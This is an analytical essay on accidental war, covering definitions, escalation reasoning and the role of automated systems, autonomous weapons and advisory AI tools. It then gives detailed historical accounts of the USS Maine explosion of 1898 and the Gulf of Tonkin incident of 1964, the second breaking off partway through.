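# Accidental War through Technical Malfunction: Historical Precedents and Automated Systems

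## What an accidental war is, and the steps that lead to one

An accidental war is one that neither government intended and that would not have begun without a malfunction, a mistake or an unauthorised act. The idea gained prominence during the Cold War, when strategists feared that a technical failure, a false alarm or an officer acting without orders could bring on a nuclear exchange (Kapitonenko, *Mistaken and Accidental Wars*, 2026). Since then, armed forces have automated more of the work of detecting attacks, identifying targets and, with some weapons, firing. Whether a machine's failure can put two states at war when neither government chose it depends a good deal on what counts as choosing.

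Invented cases help to distinguish accidental war from similar terms. Suppose two neighbouring countries, Norland and Sudland, are quarrelling over a strait. An accidental war starts if a faulty Norland radar shows missiles that do not exist, Norland bombs Sudland's airfields in response, and Sudland fights back.

Accidental escalation, which can fall short of war, is an escalatory act that a state did not intend. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) gives its causes as technical malfunction, human error and incomplete control over military forces. If a Norland anti-ship missile launches during maintenance and sinks a Sudland patrol boat, Norland has escalated by accident. Inadvertent escalation is an intended act that crosses a line the state did not know its adversary had drawn. For example, Norland might jam a Sudland radar to protect its own aircraft, unaware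 that the radar also warns Sudland of nuclear attack, and set off a nuclear alarm it did not intend. *Preventing the Unthinkable* (2022), a study of escalation between Russia and the West by the Dutch research institute HCSS, contains a scenario that fits each term: an accidental strike on NATO assets, and an attack on command and intelligence systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

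The remedies also differ. Better equipment and stricter procedures make accidental escalation rarer, but they don't help a commander whose equipment worked and who didn't know which actions the adversary would consider escalation. That commander needs information about the adversary. Threats are of little use in either case because they only deter people who know they are choosing to escalate.

A pretext is an incident used to justify a war that a government had already decided on for other reasons. For example, a Norland ferry sinks after a boiler explosion, and the Norland cabinet, which has had invasion plans ready for a year, blames a Sudland mine. In a staged incident, a party carries out or invents the attack itself and blames its adversary, as when Norland soldiers in Sudland uniforms shell a Norland customs post. Unlike a government that staged an attack, a government using a pretext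 may sincerely believe its own accusation, which is partly why cases such as the explosion of the USS *Maine* in 1898 are hard to classify.

Writers define accidental and inadvertent war differently. Modern Diplomacy's *Managing "Friction" In Ukraine* (2022) classes false warnings from malfunction or hacking under accidental rather than inadvertent nuclear war. JURIST's *Reducing Nuclear War Risks* treats accidental nuclear war as one type of inadvertent nuclear war. Scheideler (2013), in *Inadvertent War*, draws on the political scientist Alexander George and uses "inadvertent war" for wars that neither side wanted when the crisis began, whether or not anything malfunctioned. Two authors who disagree about how common inadvertent wars are may therefore be counting different things.

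### What counts as a decision for war

Quackenbush (2023) describes accidental war in the strict sense as a crisis that spirals out of control until war breaks out "despite no one having decided to go to war", but doubts that such wars occur. A rogue artillery commander, fighter pilot or submarine captain can open hostilities without orders, as The Diplomat's *North Korea and the Fallacy of Accidental Wars* (2013) points out, and so could a weapon that fires by itself. But for one salvo to become a war, ministers have to send ammunition and reinforcements, or at least refrain from ordering a ceasefire, and a sceptic can count each of those as a decision. People who agree on the facts of a case can still disagree about how much inaction amounts to a choice.

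In the broad sense of accidental war, leaders do decide to go to war, but they do so because of a false belief caused by a malfunction or a mistake. In the radar example, Norland's cabinet debates and votes, but it would have had nothing to vote on if the radar had worked. The same issue arose in 1964, when the United States launched air strikes after a false report of an attack in the Gulf of Tonkin.

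The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), suspected that the broad sense was all anyone had ever meant. "Accidents do not cause war," he wrote. "Decisions cause war." Accidents can trigger those decisions. He thought the distinction mattered because preventing accidents is only half of the remedy, and the other half is constraining what leaders decide after one happens. The distinction also means that deterrence still applies, because a frightened government with ten minutes to decide still weighs the consequences of attacking against those of waiting.

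Under the broad sense, an accidental war can be hard to distinguish from a war started on a pretext. In both, an incident occurs, a government blames its adversary, and an attack follows. The difference is whether the government would have gone to war anyway. No document can settle that outright, so historians have to infer it from earlier plans, what leaders said in private, and whether anyone tried to check the report.

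Kapitonenko would stop treating accidental and deliberate war as opposites. Leaders in a crisis often raise the risk of war on purpose, without choosing war itself, in the hope that the other side will back down first, and sometimes war follows. If nothing malfunctioned and nobody made a mistake or acted without orders, such a war falls outside the definition given at the start, even if neither side wanted it. If a malfunction turned the crisis into a war, the war falls within the definition, but the leaders are still responsible for creating a crisis in which a malfunction could do that.

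Much of the dispute over whether accidental wars have ever happened is about these definitions. Horowitz and colleagues know of no instance. Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Wars are not accidents*, calls truly inadvertent wars rare, and Pottinger and Turpin (2024) treat the idea as a fallacy. Evidence that somebody decided to go to war rules out an accidental war in the strict sense, but we would expect to find such evidence for an accidental war in the broad sense.

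### From the trigger to the other side's answer

Five steps lead from a malfunction to a war. A trigger occurs, sensors or people interpret it, someone is blamed for it, a government or a machine chooses a response, and the other side responds in turn. Something different can go wrong at each step, and the sequence can also stop at any of them.

The trigger may be a real event, such as an explosion or a stray missile, or only a machine's false reading. Schelling mentions seagulls and meteors that look like aircraft or missiles on a radar screen. Engineering cannot remove every trigger. Goldstein and Miller, in *Accidental War*, an early attack on the theory of deterrence, objected that no control system can foresee every form of aberrant behaviour, and they were surely right. But more accidents do not necessarily mean more danger of war. Schelling gave the example of bombers that an air force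 keeps permanently in the air. They may have more accidents than bombers on the ground, but a country whose bombers are safely aloft has less reason to hurry when an ambiguous warning comes in. The same policy can therefore produce more accidents and a smaller risk that one of them starts a war.

Next, a person or a machine has to report the event. A sensor can register an object that is not there, software can misclassify one that is, and a tired operator can misread a correct display. More data does not always prevent these errors. An analysis in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, describes two problems drone crews had in the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan. The "soda straw" effect is the tunnel vision that comes from watching a battlefield through a narrow camera. "Data crush" occurs when sensors deliver more than the operators can take in. A false reading does the most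 harm when nobody has an independent source to compare it with.

Attribution requires judging both who did it and whether they meant to, and people under pressure tend to treat these as one question. Sudland may trace the missile that sank its patrol boat to the right Norland launcher and still be wrong in thinking that someone ordered the launch. The Forge argues that tension makes people more likely to assume intent. Poor communication makes this worse, since Norland's explanation may arrive late or sound like an excuse. If the launcher fired by itself, there is no gunner to question, and Norland will probably not want to show its software to an adversary.

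The next step is the reply, where the main problem is time. Schelling argues that the fear of accidental war rests on one premise, that whoever strikes first gains an enormous advantage. He gives no figures, but invented ones can illustrate his reasoning. Suppose Norland expects to lose 60 units of whatever it values in a war that it starts, and 100 in a war that Sudland starts. A warning arrives, and Norland's leaders put the probability that it is real at *p*. If they strike, they lose 60 for certain. If they wait, they lose 100 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, an expected loss of 100*p*. Striking therefore has the lower expected loss once *p* exceeds 60/100, or 60 per cent. Now suppose Norland puts its missiles in submarines, where a surprise attack cannot reach them, so that it would lose only 65 if Sudland struck first. The threshold rises to 60/65, or about 92 per cent. If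 striking first brings no advantage at all, the threshold is 100 per cent and Norland can always wait for better evidence.

The false alarm changes only *p* in this calculation. How far it must raise the leaders' belief to pass the threshold depends on how vulnerable their forces are and how bad relations already were. If Norland thinks that Sudland is nervous and may strike out of fear, *p* goes up before any alarm has sounded, and Sudland can reason the same way about Norland. Real leaders do not do this arithmetic. Schelling allowed that the person in charge might be "too indecisive, or too wise" to act as fast as a computer, a hesitation that is valuable when the alarm is false.

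In the last step, Sudland responds to Norland's strike, which to Sudland is a real and deliberate attack. Norland may find the fault in its radar an hour later, but by then Sudland's airfields have already been hit. HCSS's *Back to the Brink* argues that escalation from this point easily reinforces itself, whatever started it, because not losing becomes a goal in itself. Schelling noticed that stopping is difficult even when both governments want to, because when both are on full alert, the first to stand down is exposed to the other.

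An incident does not automatically lead to escalation. Lin-Greenberg cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane and the United States held off from retaliating. The response seems to depend partly on what was lost. In wargames and surveys that The Forge attributes to Lin-Greenberg, participants responded more mildly to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. The Forge cautions, however, that states may take more risks if they expect a mild response. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike and called it off less than an hour before it was due.

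### Which steps a machine can take over

An automated system carries out a task by itself once someone switches it on, whether or not it uses AI. The computers that process signals from missile-warning satellites are an example. Many automated systems follow if-then rules written by engineers, and Horowitz and colleagues note that armed forces have used such rules for decades, including in nuclear operations. They work well in predictable settings but often badly in situations the engineers did not foresee. Machine-learning systems, which derive their behaviour from data, fail differently. For example, an adversary can feed a neural network false data that it misidentifies with high confidence.

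An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It is an automated system whose task ends in an attack. A ship's gun that shoots at any incoming missile without waiting for an order fits the description, even if its software is old and simple. Sometimes a person watches and can intervene, which Horowitz and colleagues call supervised autonomy; with full autonomy nobody is watching for some period. A drone that a pilot flies by remote control is not autonomous, since the pilot chooses the target. (The Forge counts such drones as automated systems, so its conclusions about "automation" cover more than machines that act by themselves.)

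An advisory AI tool summarises intelligence, ranks possible targets or proposes a response, but does not carry out attacks. A person decides what to do with its advice.

| Step | Automated system | Autonomous weapon | Advisory AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger occurs | Can generate a false signal | Can fire in error | Can generate a false assessment |
| Sensors or people read it | Detects and classifies objects | Classifies whatever its own sensors pick up | Summarises reports for staff |
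| Someone gets the blame | Can trace a launch point, but not a motive | Treats anything that fits its target profile as hostile | Can suggest a culprit and a motive |
| A reply follows | Only where designers have given it a rule for replying | Fires | Recommends; a person gives the order |
| The other side answers | Registers the reply as a new event | Fires back, if the other side has one switched on | Advises the other government |

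In theory the advisory tool is the safest of the three, because a person must act on its output before any force is used. This safeguard works only if the person checks the output, and an officer who approves every recommendation has in effect let the tool decide. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. The Forge links it to the shift from controlling a process to monitoring one, because people are poor at noticing rare errors in a process they only monitor. It gives the example of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, which flew into the Florida Everglades in 1972 after the crew, preoccupied with a faulty landing-gear light, did not notice that the autopilot had begun a slow descent. The article also cites the journalist Yuval Abraham for error rates of up to 10 per cent in some of the most advanced military systems, with many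 of the errors unnoticed by the people supervising.

Automation can also reduce the risk of accidental war. Horowitz and colleagues expect that good applications would make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time in a crisis, which is what a government facing a false alarm needs most. The Forge argues that the overall error rate is the wrong measure, and that what matters is how severe the errors are and how many the supervisors miss. Both can be true of the same machine. A warning system that is wrong once in ten years may be far more reliable than the watch officers it replaced, but its one error may be more dangerous than theirs if everyone has stopped doubting it.

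Unlike the other machines, a single autonomous weapon can classify an object, treat it as hostile and attack it with no person involved, which is why such weapons matter for the strict sense of accidental war. If Norland and Sudland both deployed them along the strait, the two sides could exchange fire that no officer, not even a rogue one, had ordered, possibly faster than people could intervene. Analysts call this a flash war. The two governments would still decide whether to let the fighting continue.

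## The USS Maine: an explosion blamed on an enemy

At 9.40 on the evening of 15 February 1898, an explosion destroyed the forward third of the American battleship *Maine* in the harbour of Havana, Cuba, then a Spanish colony. Of the crew of 354, 266 died, including those who died of their injuries over the following months. Only two of the dead were officers, because most officers slept near the stern and most sailors near the bow. The United States and Spain were at war ten weeks later.

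Cubans had been fighting for independence since 1895. A Spanish general, Valeriano Weyler, had forced civilians into areas near his military headquarters to cut off support for the rebels, and more than 100,000 of them died, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battleship Maine*. A new government in Madrid recalled him and promised Cuba limited autonomy, but on 12 January 1898 a mob that included Spanish army officers rioted in Havana against newspapers that favoured the reform. President William McKinley wanted a warship in Havana to protect Americans.

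Rickover (1976), in *How the Battleship Maine Was Destroyed*, describes how abruptly McKinley sent a warship to Havana. The Spanish minister in Washington had warned on 20 January that Spain would regard such a visit as unfriendly and as a first step towards intervention. On the morning of 24 January the State Department told him that American ships would call at Cuban ports soon, and the same afternoon that the *Maine* was on its way. It arrived the next day. Rickover thinks McKinley hurried so that Spain would have no time to object. By one estimate, the haste left anyone in Havana only about 18 hours to lay a mine before the ship came in, which matters to the later argument about a mine.

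The ship's captain, Charles Sigsbee, immediately believed he was under attack and posted sentries to repel boarders when he reached the deck. No boarders came, and Spanish and Cuban rescuers picked up survivors. In his telegram to Washington that night, Sigsbee wrote that "public opinion should be suspended until further report."

Even inside the Navy Department, people disagreed about the cause of the explosion. The Navy Secretary, John Long, noticed that people who wanted to stay out of Cuba believed it was an accident, while those who wanted to intervene were sure that the Spanish had sunk the ship. Philip Alger, the Navy's leading ordnance expert, told a Washington newspaper that he knew of no mine that had ever set off a ship's magazine, where its ammunition is stored, and that a coal fire was a more likely cause. Theodore Roosevelt, then Long's deputy, complained that Alger was taking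 the "Spanish side". Roosevelt was not neutral himself. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Remember the Maine* quotes him as writing in 1895 that he would "welcome almost any war".

Officials on both sides reduced the question of blame to whether the explosion had started inside or outside the hull. They reasoned that an internal explosion was probably an accident for which Spain was not to blame, while an external one was probably deliberate, and Spain was answerable for it because the ship lay in a Spanish harbour. This reasoning could be wrong, since a saboteur could have smuggled a bomb aboard, and Cuban rebels had a motive to lay a mine and let Spain take the blame. But investigators could examine the wreck for signs of where the explosion had started.

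### What the inquiries found

Three American naval officers under Captain William Sampson opened a court of inquiry in Havana on 21 February, after Washington had turned down a Spanish request for a joint investigation. The court's divers worked in nearly opaque water, sometimes several feet deep in mud, and often could not describe what they had felt. Everyone was puzzled by the damage at frame 18, one of the hull's ribs, numbered from the bow. There, just forward of the magazines that had exploded, the keel had buckled upwards into an upside-down V. The broken section was about 30 feet above its normal position.

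The U.S. Navy's *Report of the Naval Court of Inquiry*, dated 21 March, concluded that this damage "could have been produced only by the explosion of a mine" under the ship, and that the mine set off two or more magazines. It found no negligence by the crew and no evidence of who had laid the mine.

The court had not established that only a mine could have damaged the keel in this way. The one technical expert it consulted about the keel, Commander George Converse, said he found it difficult to see how a magazine explosion alone could have had that effect, but he was not sure whether a mine like the one he had in mind could have exploded the magazines. The court did not call Alger, or Charles Munroe, an authority on explosives who had offered to help. It ruled out a cause inside the ship largely on the word of the ship's own officers, who would have been at fault if there had been one. It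 noted that coal had never caught fire by itself on the *Maine* but, as Fisher (2009) observes in *Destruction of the Maine (1898)*, did not mention that this had happened on other American warships. Rickover doubts that any inquiry would have blamed a mine if the ship had blown up in the same way in a friendly port.

The Spanish inquiry had started while the wreck was still burning. Its head, Captain Pedro del Peral, had little evidence beyond the reports of three officers who had circled the ship in a small boat, and on 20 February he reported an internal explosion. Spain sent its full findings to Washington on 2 April. The water had been calm and the ship motionless, so a mine could hardly have gone off by bumping the hull. Somebody would have had to fire it electrically, and nobody had found wires. Witnesses had seen no column of water, and no dead fish had floated up, as they usually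 do after an underwater explosion. Cox (2018), in *Remember the Maine! To Hell with Spain!*, writes that the American press ignored the Spanish conclusion, but at least one small newspaper, the Oregon City Courier, printed a synopsis alongside the American findings in *Views of Spain* on 1 April. Spain obviously wanted the answer to be an accident, but the Americans could have checked most of these points themselves.

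The US Navy was able to examine the wreck much more closely in 1911, after Army engineers built a ring of steel cylinders around it and pumped out the water. A board under Rear Admiral Charles Vreeland rejected the Sampson court's main evidence, deciding that gases from the exploding magazines could account for the V-shaped keel. But between frames 28 and 31, about 45 feet further aft, the board found bottom plating that had folded inwards beneath a magazine holding propellant for the ship's 6-inch guns. It concluded that a charge outside the hull had exploded there and ignited the magazine.

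The 1911 board also blamed a mine, but it placed the mine elsewhere and rejected the first court's reason for believing there had been one. Even so, people often cite the board as confirming the 1898 verdict. Rickover guesses that the members did not ask whether there had been a mine at all because the question would have been awkward thirteen years after a war fought to the cry "Remember the Maine".

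In the 1970s Rickover, an American admiral, had two specialists in explosion damage to ships, Ib Hansen and Robert Price, study the photographs from 1911. They traced the first explosion to the 6-inch magazine. In their reconstruction, the blast nearly cut the ship in two, leaving the bow attached by little more than the keel. The bow rolled to starboard as it sank, and the forward end of the after part went down as it flooded. Together these movements forced the keel up into its V shape. Hansen and Price saw none of the tearing that a nearby mine would have caused in the plating at frames 28 to 31. They thought the most likely cause was a fire in A-16, the coal bunker next to the magazine.

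Such a fire can start without a spark because freshly broken coal reacts with oxygen and gives off heat. If the heat cannot escape, the reaction speeds up until the coal begins to burn. A single steel wall, an eighth or a quarter of an inch thick depending on the account, separated bunker A-16 from the magazine. A fire against that wall could heat the powder on the other side until it ignited, and one charge would then set off others. Fisher counts more than 20 bunker fires reported on American naval ships from 1894 to 1908. On 27 January 1898, less than three weeks before the *Maine* exploded, an investigative board warned the Navy Secretary that a coal fire could detonate a neighbouring magazine.

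In 1998 the National Geographic Society paid Advanced Marine Enterprises (AME) to model both explanations by computer. Fisher summarises the results. A fire close to the wall could have heated the nearest powder canister, four inches away, to more than 645°F (340°C) within four hours, enough to ignite it. A wooden keg holding 100 pounds of black powder could also have sunk the ship, if whoever placed it had both skill and luck. AME considered a mine more likely, mainly because of the inward fold in the plating, but did not call its findings definitive. The experts who had worked with Rickover and some of AME's own analysts rejected its conclusions.

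### Why the same steel supports two theories

The argument over the plating is hard to settle because both theories include a magazine explosion directly above it, which should have pushed the steel outwards. AME used this against the fire theory, arguing that an internal explosion alone would have bent the plate out, not in. Fahey (2023), in *Why did the USS Maine explode?*, uses it against the mine theory, arguing that a mine would have pushed the plate in first and the magazine explosion would then have smashed it back flat against the outside of the hull.

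The important question is therefore what bent the plate last. According to the internal theory, it was bent by water rushing into the broken hull and by the weight of the ship settling on weak half-inch steel. Fahey, a historian with the US Navy, adds that the plate has scars on its inner face and none on its outer one. The internal theory so far explains this piece of evidence better, though this conclusion relies on photographs of steel that had spent 13 years in a harbour.

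The Maine could have exploded from within without a coal fire, and the fire is the weaker part of the theory. McSherry, in *How Likely was a Coal Bunker Fire Aboard the Battleship MAINE?*, objects that nobody saw, smelled or felt one. An engineer inspected bunker A-16 between ten and eleven that morning, and its recorded temperature was 59 degrees Fahrenheit (15°C). At 7.45 that evening, less than two hours before the explosion, he looked into two empty bunkers next to it and noticed no heat. The fire alarms, which tended to go off for no reason, stayed silent. The coal was of a kind that seldom ignites by itself, and it had been aboard for more than two and a half months, by which time the danger has usually passed. McSherry also criticises the 1998 model for starting the bunker's temperature at 100 degrees instead of 59. The reaction in the coal doubles in speed with every 15 to 20 degrees,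 so the simulated fire began at least four times too fast.

Fahey concedes that there is no direct proof of a fire, but replies that nobody had inspected the bunker itself for almost 12 hours, long enough for one to develop. Rickover adds that such fires often smouldered deep in the coal without producing smoke or warming the air near the alarm. This is a better answer to the morning inspection than to the evening one, or to McSherry's point that engineers routinely put a hand on the bunker walls as they passed.

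There is no direct evidence for a mine either, since nobody has produced a wire, a fragment or a credible confession. McSherry's *Why Did the Battleship Maine Sink?* argues that the most likely culprits were Cuban revolutionaries who wanted to draw the United States into their war, and infers their guilt from motive and means. A magazine explosion destroys most traces of its cause, so missing evidence counts for less than usual against either theory. The comparison then depends on how likely each cause was to begin with. Coal fires were a known hazard on ships like the *Maine*, whereas a mine needed people to build it, plant it under the eyes of a watchful crew and keep quiet about it ever afterwards. Alger's argument that mines do not set off magazines is weaker, because mines did so on two Russian battleships in the war with Japan a few years later, although those ships carried less stable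 powder.

Cox, writing as director of the Navy's history office, finds a mine "highly unlikely", but he also sees weaknesses in the coal fire theory and thinks the cause may never be known. The loss of the *Maine* was therefore probably due to a malfunction, but this is unproven. If a mine did sink the ship, the explosion was a real attack, but hardly anyone now believes that the Spanish government ordered it. Americans who blamed Madrid were therefore wrong on either theory.

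### From the explosion to the declaration of war

Two days after the explosion, William Randolph Hearst's *New York Journal* announced that an enemy's "infernal machine" had split the ship in two, and printed a drawing of a mine with wires running to a Spanish fort. Cox reports that the *Journal* and its rival, the *New York World*, offered rewards for the conviction of the criminals, one of them $50,000. But according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Destruction of the U.S.S. Maine*, the public did not immediately demand war, and most Americans accepted that the ship might have been lost by accident.

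The government prepared for war before it had an official finding on the cause of the explosion. On 28 February Long, McKinley and the Assistant Secretary of State discussed a message from Fitzhugh Lee, the American consul general in Havana, who was almost certain that a mine had caused the explosion and equally sure that the Spanish government had no part in it. On 6 March McKinley put the Navy's ordnance bureau on a war footing. The House voted unanimously for $50 million in defence spending on 8 March, and the Senate did the same on 9 March, 12 days before the court signed its findings.

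Then news arrived that Spanish torpedo boats were preparing to cross the Atlantic. A naval planning board that included Roosevelt thought the fighting would be easier if war began before the boats arrived, and on 16 March it asked Long to speed up the court's work. This was a mild form of the pressure Schelling considered most dangerous, the advantage of moving first. McKinley resisted it and refused to treat the boats as a cause for war.

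McKinley received the court's report on 25 March and sent it to Congress on 28 March. In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Report of the Naval Court*, he asked for "deliberate consideration" and said he trusted Spain's sense of justice. By then the two governments were already negotiating over Cuba's future. Between 26 and 28 March, Washington told Madrid to end the forced resettlement of civilians and give Cuba full self-government. When asked what full self-government meant, Washington said it meant independence. Rickover judges that war was almost inevitable from that point. The Spanish queen regent proclaimed a ceasefire in Cuba, and her minister delivered the news on 10 April, but the ceasefire fell short of McKinley's demands.

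On 11 April President McKinley asked Congress for authority to end the war in Cuba by force. He argued that the loss of the *Maine* showed Spain could not even guarantee the safety of an American warship on a peaceful visit to Havana, but he did not accuse Spain of sinking it. His argument did not require anyone to identify a culprit, but it did depend on the court's least reliable finding, that the explosion came from outside the hull. If coal had caused the explosion, Spain would not have failed in any duty to the ship.

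Congress passed a joint resolution on 19 April, and McKinley signed it the next day. It demanded that Spain withdraw from Cuba and directed him to use force if necessary. It described conditions in Cuba as "culminating, as they have, in the destruction of a United States battle ship". The Navy began a blockade, Spain declared war on 23 April, and on 25 April Congress declared that a state of war had existed since the 21st.

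That vote came 69 days after the explosion, so there was time to consult the experts whom the court left out. With missiles on a radar screen, there would be only minutes to decide. Rickover contrasts the court's work with the French inquiry into the battleship *Iéna*, lost to a magazine explosion in 1907. That inquiry was far more thorough, but the French were working in their own port and faced no prospect of war.

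### The explosion and the quarrel over Cuba

Historians once treated the explosion as the main cause of the war. According to the encyclopedia article *Maine, U.S.S., Sinking of the*, more recent writers point instead to American policy towards Cuba throughout the nineteenth century. They argue that Spain and the United States were heading for conflict, and would have continued to do so even if the sinking had been forgotten.

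Louis Pérez, a historian of Cuba, has done much to shift the debate. His 1989 article "The Meaning of the *Maine*" examines, according to Hilton, how the American public received the sinking and how histories of the war have described it since. His later book, *The War of 1898*, also examines the idea that public opinion pushed the country into war, according to a synopsis from the bookseller Powell's. In it, Pérez argues that American leaders had long seen control of Cuba as central to their country's security and interests. He also objects to the name "Spanish-American War" because it leaves out the Cubans, who had been fighting Spain for three years when the Americans arrived. If he is right, an account of the war that begins with a burning coal bunker starts too late. The accident might explain why Americans were angry in the spring of 1898, but their government already had an interest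 in Cuba.

The U.S. Navy's actions fit this reading. It had held the *Maine* ready for an emergency in Cuba since October 1897. On 11 January 1898, a day before the Havana riot, it told its European squadron to keep men whose enlistments were about to run out.

There is evidence on the other side too. Rickover points out that McKinley would hardly have sent a battleship within range of Havana's guns if he had expected war soon, and that Spain sent one of its best cruisers on a courtesy visit to New York that February. Rickover thinks that if the Sampson court had found an internal explosion, or had said it didn't know the cause, war might have been avoided, "although the chance was slim". Fahey believes that the loss of the ship probably made war inevitable, especially once the court had blamed a mine. The Naval History and Heritage Command calls the loss a "catalyst". According to the Society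 for Historians of American Foreign Relations (SHAFR), the explosion's true cause mattered less in 1898 than what people believed it to be.

Congress debated this war for days and voted for it, so it was not accidental in the strict sense. It was accidental in the broad sense only if the explosion was a malfunction and there would have been no war without it. Both claims are uncertain, and the second looks weaker. Washington and Madrid broke with each other over Cuban independence, which Spain would not grant and the rebels would not give up, and that dispute would have existed in April 1898 even if the *Maine* had not sunk. The sinking left McKinley less time to find a peaceful way out. He had to hold back an impatient Congress, and in Rickover's account he could look for a peaceful solution only while the court was still sitting.

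McKinley, at least, did not treat the *Maine* simply as a pretext for war. Congress expected his war message on 6 April, but he held it back for five days, partly to let Americans leave Cuba and partly because he still hoped Spain would give way.

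## The Gulf of Tonkin: a false contact reported as an attack

On 5 August 1964 the United States bombed North Vietnam in retaliation for an attack that, unlike the explosion of the *Maine*, had not taken place. The night before, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, the *Maddox* and the *Turner Joy*, had reported approaching torpedo boats and fired into the darkness for almost two hours.

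Most of the evidence about the error comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence for the United States by intercepting communications and other electronic emissions. *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, by NSA historian Robert Hanyok, reconstructs the night from the agency's own files. The NSA printed the study in a classified journal in 2001 and did not release it publicly until 2005. According to the National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005), senior officials had resisted releasing it because they feared comparisons with the intelligence behind the Iraq war.

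A real clash had taken place two days earlier, on 2 August, and people often treat the two as one event. The United States responded to that clash with a note of protest to North Vietnam, but it launched an air raid after the false report of 4 August.

### The raids, the patrols and the clash of 2 August

In 1964 communist North Vietnam was supporting an insurgency against the U.S.-backed government of South Vietnam. Under a covert American programme called Operations Plan 34A, small fast boats raided the North Vietnamese coast. Americans planned the raids and trained the crews, who were mostly South Vietnamese, but did not go on the raids themselves. In July, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008), General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Saigon, switched the raids from landing commandos to shelling the shore from the boats.

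Meanwhile the US Navy was sending destroyers along the same coast on Desoto patrols. Each carried a van full of radio-intercept equipment, and the *Maddox* had permission to come within eight nautical miles of the mainland and four nautical miles of the islands. Different officers ran the two programmes, and officials in Washington thought of them as separate, but the patrols collected information that the raiders could use. Hanyok also found that the Navy had told its listening stations that the patrols' real purpose was to "stimulate and record" North Vietnamese reactions.

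On the night of 30 July, raiders fired on the islands of Hon Me and Hon Ngu. By the morning of 1 August the *Maddox* was nine miles from Hon Me, and anyone on the island could reasonably have taken the raid and the warship for a single operation. The administration never considered that possibility, but NSA did. On 2 August it warned American commands in the region that the attacks on Hon Me had led Hanoi to prepare for further attacks, but it left the *Maddox* off the distribution list. The United States escalated inadvertently, because it intended both the raids and the patrols but did not know that North Vietnam would treat them as one attack.

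The crew of the *Maddox* learned from other intercepts that boats were coming to attack the ship. That afternoon, in clear weather, three torpedo boats gave chase. The destroyer fired three warning shots at about 3.05 p.m., the boats launched torpedoes that missed, and jets from the carrier *Ticonderoga* attacked the boats. One machine-gun bullet hit the *Maddox*. All three boats returned home, one of them with four dead out of a crew of twelve. The Johnson administration insisted that the North Vietnamese had fired first.

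Even the one real attack may have been an accidental escalation that Hanoi did not want. The Americans intercepted an order from naval headquarters in Haiphong that the boats should not fight by day. Headquarters had written this order about two hours before the attack order went out, but transmission was so slow that the two arrived within minutes of each other. US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara thought a local commander might have acted on impulse. In 1997, according to notes by Historians Against the War, the director of Hanoi's Institute of Military History confirmed that a local commander had acted on his own initiative.

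President Lyndon Johnson chose not to retaliate. According to the Lyndon B. Johnson Library's *The Gulf of Tonkin Attacks of August 1964*, he sent Hanoi a protest, strengthened the patrol and ordered it to destroy any force that attacked again. The protest note threatened "grave consequences" for another attack. Maxwell Taylor, his ambassador in Saigon, complained that a failure to respond would suggest that the United States "flinches from direct confrontation". Johnson would find it harder to hold back a second time because he had not retaliated for the first attack and had threatened consequences for another.

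### A night of false contacts

The crews had good reason to expect another attack. South Vietnamese boats shelled the coast again on the night of 3 August, and Hanoi accused the destroyers of taking part. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol from the *Maddox*, had already warned that North Vietnam "considers itself at war with us". His ships were poorly equipped for a night battle because the *Maddox*'s long-range air-search radar and the *Turner Joy*'s fire-control radar were out of order.

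At 7.15 a.m. on 4 August in Washington, which was eleven hours behind the Gulf, a Marine listening post at Phu Bai in South Vietnam sent a top-priority alert about a possible naval operation against the patrol that night. A follow-up named three boats that had orders to prepare for military operations. The intercepted message did not mention a target. The Marines had inferred one, but Herrick did not know that. He took the alert as a report of an actual North Vietnamese plan and told his superiors that an attack was imminent.

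Just after nine, the *Maddox*'s radar showed two ships and three aircraft, the ships at least 40 miles away. The ships came no closer than 27 miles before they disappeared from the radar. Another contact appeared 15 miles away at 10.08 and disappeared at 10.31. Pilots flew to the spot and could see the destroyers' wakes clearly, but no boats. At 10.34 the *Maddox* picked up what looked like a boat closing at nearly 40 knots. Three minutes later it seemed to turn away at a distance of 6,200 yards, and officers in the ship's combat information centre thought it had launched a torpedo. North Vietnamese crews had instructions to launch from under 1,000 yards, so a torpedo launched from that distance would have had almost no chance of hitting.

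The *Maddox*'s sonar operator had noticed a spike of noise but had not called it a torpedo; the officers in the information centre did. According to a message that reached the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1964) three days later, men aboard the *Maddox*, including Herrick, had heard the torpedo running. The *Turner Joy*'s sonar did not pick up a torpedo at any time that night.

Both ships opened fire at about 10.40 and began swerving to avoid torpedoes. In a hard turn the rudder reflected the noise of the ship's own propellers, and the *Maddox*'s sonar operators mistook the echo for a torpedo. Each evasive turn therefore led to a new torpedo report, which prompted another turn, and this could have continued with no other vessels in the Gulf. The destroyers counted more than 20 torpedoes.

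The radar contacts came from all directions, lasted a few sweeps and disappeared. The crews took some of these disappearances for hits, although the real boats on 2 August had stayed afloat after several hits. The operator of the *Maddox*'s main gun director suspected he was aiming at wave tops. The ships fired more than 370 shells between them. A few sailors reported seeing lights or a white streak in the water. James Stockdale, a naval pilot who flew low over the ships for more than 90 minutes, recalled "nothing there but black water and American firepower".

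Herrick questioned his crew. At 1.27 p.m. Washington time, less than an hour after the firing stopped, he reported that a review "makes many reported contacts and torpedoes fired appear doubtful". He suggested that freak weather and overeager sonarmen might account for many of the reports, and he asked for a complete evaluation before anyone took further action. At 2.48 p.m. he partly reversed himself, saying he was "certain that original ambush was bonafide", though he could not estimate how many boats had been there. The *Maddox*'s captain, Herbert Ogier, also doubted everything except the first radar contact, according to the American Legion's *The Mysteries of Tonkin Gulf*. Both men were surest about the start of the incident, which the warning had prepared them for.

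### How the intercepts became proof

After Herrick's message, Washington had only contradictory testimony from the ships and the pilots. Two intercepts, the morning's warning and an apparent North Vietnamese report on the battle, seemed to resolve the contradiction. Hanyok argues that the Americans misread both.

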